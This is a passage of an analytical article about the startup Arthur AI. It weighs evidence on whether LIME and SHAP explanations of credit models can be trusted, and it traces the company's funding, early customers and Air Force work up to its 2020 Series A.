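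In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a program that worked much like a counterfactual explanation. They gave some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying down debt, and promised approval to those who completed them. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The promise removed one weakness that the 2020 review had identified, which was that the lender's rules might change while the applicant was following the advice.

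### Whether the explanations can be trusted

LIME and SHAP calculate explanations after the model has produced its output, rather than reading them from the model itself. Critics object that these explanations can be misleading or conflict with those of another method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, named this conflict and reported that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that someone can also deliberately build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking explanations.

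To reduce the disagreement between explanation methods, Arthur researchers Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained neural networks to be accurate and to produce similar explanations under two different methods (*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, 2023). On housing data, the two methods' agreement on the relative importance of inputs rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement between LIME and another method not used in training rose from 56 to 79 percent. On an electricity dataset, the technique reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

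They acknowledge that agreement between methods does not by itself make a model easier to understand, and two methods can agree on a wrong answer. The technique also requires the customer to retrain the model, which a monitoring company cannot do from outside. They defend explanations more modestly, as one signal to use alongside other checks. This defense applies more easily to the Dumbarton Oaks project, where better labels could confirm the diagnosis, than to a rejection letter.

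### The FinRegLab tests

FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested commercial explanation tools, including Arthur's, on lending models. FinRegLab's fact sheet *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) lists Arthur with six other companies, including Fiddler. One FinRegLab press release names only the other six, so Arthur may have joined late.

The researchers built four models for approving credit cards. The simplest was a standard statistical model with just over 40 inputs, and the most complex was a neural network with several hundred. They applied the seven companies' tools and several open-source ones, then tested three qualities:

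- Fidelity: whether the tool picked out inputs that really affected the model's predictions.
- Consistency: whether different tools picked the same inputs for the same model.
- Usability: whether the information helped someone do a task, such as making the model fairer.

To test fidelity, they changed the inputs that a tool had identified as important and measured how far the predictions moved. They then did the same with inputs chosen at random and with closely related inputs. With the best tools, changing the inputs identified as important moved predictions more than changing the others did. With the worst, it moved them less, and sometimes in an unexpected direction.

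The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models, which most need explaining. No tool was best at every task. The tools agreed more once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. FinRegLab does not link these results to named vendors, so they are evidence that such a tool can work but not of how well Arthur's worked.

The usability results weaken one part of Arthur's pitch. Alexander had presented finding the inputs behind a disparity as a step toward fixing it. Blattner and colleagues found that dropping those inputs did not make the models significantly fairer and made them much less accurate. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better. Arthur's platform offered some automated fixes, but the published results do not show whether those fixes resembled the successful methods.

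### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later research has found that SHAP can produce different explanations for the same decision when it is rerun. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and repeated each explanation five times, with a new random sample of 100 comparison records each time. This is the baseline problem from the invented credit model, except that the baseline is chosen at random.

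The effect varied greatly. With one type of neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top reason differed in 43 percent of the comparisons between two runs. With the same type of network on a much smaller German credit dataset, the usual top reason stayed first in about 96 percent of runs. Even there, one rejected applicant got two lists of three top reasons that shared no reasons. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was made with high confidence.

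Two studies from 2025 also tested the methods on financial data. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest inputs consistently, but its rankings of those in between varied. *Beyond single-model XAI* found both LIME and SHAP unstable on bank and home-equity loan data and left them out of its main analysis.

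Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. A single run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly 10 seconds per applicant. Alexander had said that Arthur explained every prediction, so repeating each explanation would have multiplied the computing time unless Arthur used a faster method.

Other researchers argue that better sampling cannot solve the whole problem. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what an explanation adds to someone's knowledge of a model beyond the prediction itself. In the invented credit model, it adds a great deal. Anyone who knows that the model is a weighted sum can divide the −3 for income by the $6,000 shortfall to find the income weight, 0.5 per $1,000. That weight applies to every applicant.

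They prove that common explanations add nothing in this sense for a model that could take almost any form. SHAP, for instance, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Counterfactuals become informative if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Without that limit, an applicant who would get a loan with an income of $52,000 could not assume that $53,000 would also be enough.

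FinRegLab's better results are consistent with this. FinRegLab checked whether the named inputs affected a model's predictions, which is the minimum a lender needs to write an honest rejection letter. Günther and colleagues checked whether the explanation reveals how the model behaves more generally, a higher standard that matters more to an auditor. They suggest that developers also disclose how simple or stable the model is, or give explanations that hold for a range of similar applicants.

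A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by using a model that people can read directly. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes several kinds, including scoring systems with small whole-number weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this option and the counterargument that it may lose too much accuracy. Where a simple model is accurate enough, a bank has little need to buy explanations, though it still has to watch for drift and bias.

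## Seed money, first customers and growth to December 2020

Arthur raised $3.3 million in its seed round in 2019 and $15 million in its Series A round in December 2020.

### Self-funding and the seed round

Wenchel told AlleyWatch that Arthur was "accidentally profitable" during its six months without outside capital. He did not say who was paying the company, how much or for what. Arthur sold expert workshops and hands-on support as well as software, so some of the early income may have come from advice rather than a finished product. Profit also comes more easily to a business with few staff, particularly if its founders take little pay.

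The seed round closed in August 2019, according to Glover. If the self-funded months ended then, they began around February, which roughly fits the March 2019 start dates on the founders' staff profiles. The round closed 16 months before Volpi's December 2020 post for Index Ventures, though he recalled the gap as two years.

Work-Bench and Index co-led the round. Other investors included the venture capital firm Homebrew and Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang's firm, AME Ventures.

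### The investors' reasons

Work-Bench based its case mainly on conversations with data executives at large companies, whom it met at quarterly machine learning roundtables and at dinners. Some of their companies had one central data science group that was still showing senior managers what data could do, while others had specialists spread across their product teams and several models in production. Trust in AI was among the most common concerns at both kinds of company. Work-Bench added that attackers might tamper with models, and that regulators were demanding more disclosure, even from lightly regulated companies that had to comply with GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

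These conversations were useful evidence because the executives were possible buyers. But executives who attend a machine learning roundtable probably care about the subject more than most, and sharing a concern does not mean they would buy a product to address it. Work-Bench does not say how many would have paid for a monitoring product, or whether any later bought Arthur's.

Index put more weight on the founder. Volpi says he had to go "down a bit of a rabbit hole on AI technology" before he was convinced that companies needed monitoring. He calls founders like Wenchel "practitioner-entrepreneurs" and compares him to Jay Kreps, who developed the data software Kafka at LinkedIn before starting Confluent, and to Spencer Kimball and Peter Mattis, who conceived the database CockroachDB while working at Square.

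A founder of this kind knows the problem as a customer would, but the former employer may have been an unusual customer. Volpi describes Capital One as an early adopter of many technologies, so a product that suited the bank might have been more than an ordinary company needed. He also names only founders whom Index backed and still admires, so his examples don't show how often similar founders fail.

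The day after Arthur's launch, Homebrew (2019) explained why it had invested. It liked the founding team's mix of operational experience, academic grounding and activism. It also thought that companies might one day be liable for biased or faulty algorithms. Such liability would give them a reason to buy monitoring even if their models had never caused trouble.

### The launch and the growth figures

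Arthur had 10 employees at its public launch in December 2019, according to Glover. It was accepting "a limited number of innovation platforms", which probably meant partner organizations. Homebrew wrote that early customers in several industries were already using the product, and that financial and health care companies were particularly interested.

Wenchel told AlleyWatch a year later, at the end of 2020, that Arthur had 17 people. That is 70 percent more than the 10 Glover reported at launch, but the starting figure is uncertain. Hines's CV lists a staff of five when he joined in 2020, after Glover's report. One count may be wrong, or Glover and Hines may have counted part-time staff differently.

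The only customer count, about 20 businesses, comes from the Wall Street Journal story in Arthur's pitch deck. The newspaper did not say how many were paying or how many were only trying the product, as Humana was at the time. There is no count from another date to show how fast Arthur was gaining customers.

Arthur announced in December 2020 that its revenue had grown by 300 percent in six months. Taken literally, this means that revenue quadrupled. Arthur published neither the starting figure nor the final one, so revenue could have risen from $50,000 to $200,000 or from $500,000 to $2 million. The company also did not say whether it was comparing two single months or two longer periods.

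One contract can produce such a jump when starting revenue is small. For example, if Arthur earned $20,000 a month, a new client paying $60,000 a month would quadruple its revenue. Arthur credited the growth to large companies "like Humana" and to companies built around AI "like Truebill", but did not say how much each contributed.

Wenchel attributed much of the increase to the pandemic. He told AlleyWatch that businesses had moved services online faster, and that changes in consumer habits had "wreaked havoc" on models trained on older data. This is plausible, since other companies reported drift in the same months. But it also means that the period was unusually good for selling monitoring software and is a poor guide to sales in an ordinary year.

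### The first customers

Five customers appear by name in the records of these two years. The evidence that they used the product varies a good deal.

| Customer | First named | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Work-Bench, seed announcement | In use, purpose unknown |
| Harvard | Work-Bench, seed announcement | In use, probably on the Dumbarton Oaks project |
| Humana | Wall Street Journal, June 2020 | Pilot from May 2020, apparently a paying customer by December |
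| Truebill | Arthur, December 2020 | Use on models in production |
| Bloomberg | AlleyWatch, December 2020 | Deployment, with no details |

Truebill, a personal finance app, is the clearest example of a customer making full use of Arthur's software. Chris Poirer, its vice president of data, said in Arthur's funding announcement that his team had many models in production and could check them "at a glance". He said the software also helped the team diagnose and fix models, which reduced downtime. Poirer described routine use rather than a trial, but he gave no figures for errors caught or hours saved, and testimonials in a supplier's own press release are always favorable.

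By December, Arthur was crediting Humana with part of its revenue growth, so the insurer was probably paying by then. The payments could have been for a longer pilot, though, and neither company published the pilot's results.

Bloomberg appears only in AlleyWatch's introduction to its interview with Wenchel. Arthur's press release doesn't mention Bloomberg, and Wenchel named only Humana and Truebill in his post for Arthur about the round. The claim may still be true, since large companies often restrict how suppliers use their names, but it is unclear whether Bloomberg had one team testing the product or many models connected to it.

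None of the five is a bank, although banks had inspired the company and were the main audience for its explanations of credit decisions. Homebrew's *Maximize AI Performance, Minimize AI Risk* (2021) reports that Arthur had commercial agreements with several large health care, financial services and enterprise clients. The financial clients may have included banks that did not want publicity, but Homebrew names none.

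Arthur was certainly looking for customers. Its June 2020 pitch deck appears in the online collection of the FinTech Innovation Lab New York, a program that introduces young companies to executives at banks and other financial institutions. Arthur therefore probably took part in the 2020 program, though no announced sale can be traced to it.

Arthur also formed a partnership with Algorithmia, which sold software for deploying and managing models in production. In Arthur's published example, a developer adds a few lines of code around the model's prediction function. The code sends the input and output to Arthur each time Algorithmia's service runs the model. According to a notice from the FinTech Innovation Lab, customers could also use drift to trigger automatic retraining, or run different versions of a model against each other. Neither announcement is dated, but Arthur's cites Algorithmia's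 2021 report on business use of machine learning, so the partnership probably began after the Series A.

### The Air Force and O'Sullivan's protest

O'Sullivan ran Arthur's commercial operations when Work-Bench named the Air Force as a customer. About a year earlier, she had resigned from Clarifai after asking whether its technology would be used in weapons.

The same question applies to the Air Force's use of Arthur, and Work-Bench's announcement does not answer it. The announcement describes the Air Force's and Harvard's uses of the product together, as responding to performance problems, making models' decisions clearer and catching unwanted outcomes. That description could apply to a model that predicts when an aircraft needs repair or one that identifies targets.

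Arthur AI was no more specific in a later statement about its work for the Defense Department. It listed the Air Force, Army and Navy among the federal bodies it had worked with, and presented monitoring as a way to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department introduced those principles in February 2020, after the Air Force had become a customer, so they cannot have been the reason for the original sale.

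O'Sullivan discussed military work in two interviews after joining Arthur. She told UNC Alumni that she would have found it hard to work even on ordinary weapons. She particularly objected to the Clarifai project because a drone would need object localization, the ability to find an object's position in an image, to select and destroy its own targets. No regulation prevented that use.

In the Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*, she recalls trying to limit Clarifai's customers and the projects it accepted from the Defense Department, in order to remove autonomous weapons from its plans. In this account, her objection left room for some defense work and was narrower than the rule in her ACLU essay.

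O'Sullivan also told the Nobel Women's Initiative that AI models are brittle and fail unpredictably when conditions change. Software that detects such failures could prevent an accident in a military system, which would fit her description of Arthur as a source of "safety controls". It could also make a weapon more dependable, and so more useful to its users. She does not mention the Air Force in either interview, and her opinion of the sale and her part in it remain unknown.

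### The Series A

Arthur announced its $15 million Series A on December 9, 2020. Index led the round, and Acrew Capital and Plexo Capital invested for the first time. Homebrew, Work-Bench and AME Ventures invested again. The round brought Arthur's total funding to $18.3 million.

Every named seed investor invested again, which is a good sign because investors usually see a company's accounts before they put in more money. But they also had an existing stake to protect. Acrew and Plexo had no such stake, so their decisions to invest are more independent evidence that Arthur was doing well. Homebrew says the commercial agreements had earned Arthur "the right to raise a strong Series A round". The announcements do not give the company's valuation, which would have shown how much investors expected from it.

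Wenchel told AlleyWatch that strong interest in AI had let Arthur approach only the investors it most wanted. Assembling a diverse group took extra work, which he considered essential for a company concerned with bias.

Arthur probably needed the money to pay for its growing staff. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including office and computing costs, a staff that grew steadily from 10 to 17 would have cost about $2.7 million over the year, more than four-fifths of the seed round. Revenue would have covered part of this, but Wenchel expected to more than double the staff within the next year, and 35 people would cost $7 million a year at the same assumed rate.

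He planned to hire engineers and expand the sales and marketing teams. The company was also preparing tools for models that work with text and images, which he said required "a whole new way of thinking about ML". Drift is harder to measure in photographs than in a table of loan applicants, because a photograph has no categories to compare and the brightness of a single pixel reveals little about what the picture contains.

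Wenchel cited a forecast that the market for AI governance, which includes monitoring, would reach $424 million by 2026. A company with a tenth of that market would have sales of about $42 million a year. Wenchel thought the forecast was far too low, which is unsurprising for a founder raising money. The investors' return depended partly on whether he was right.

The venture capital firms Acrew and Greycroft led a $42 million Series B in September 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arthur.ai raises $42M to optimize AI applications’ accuracy* (2022).
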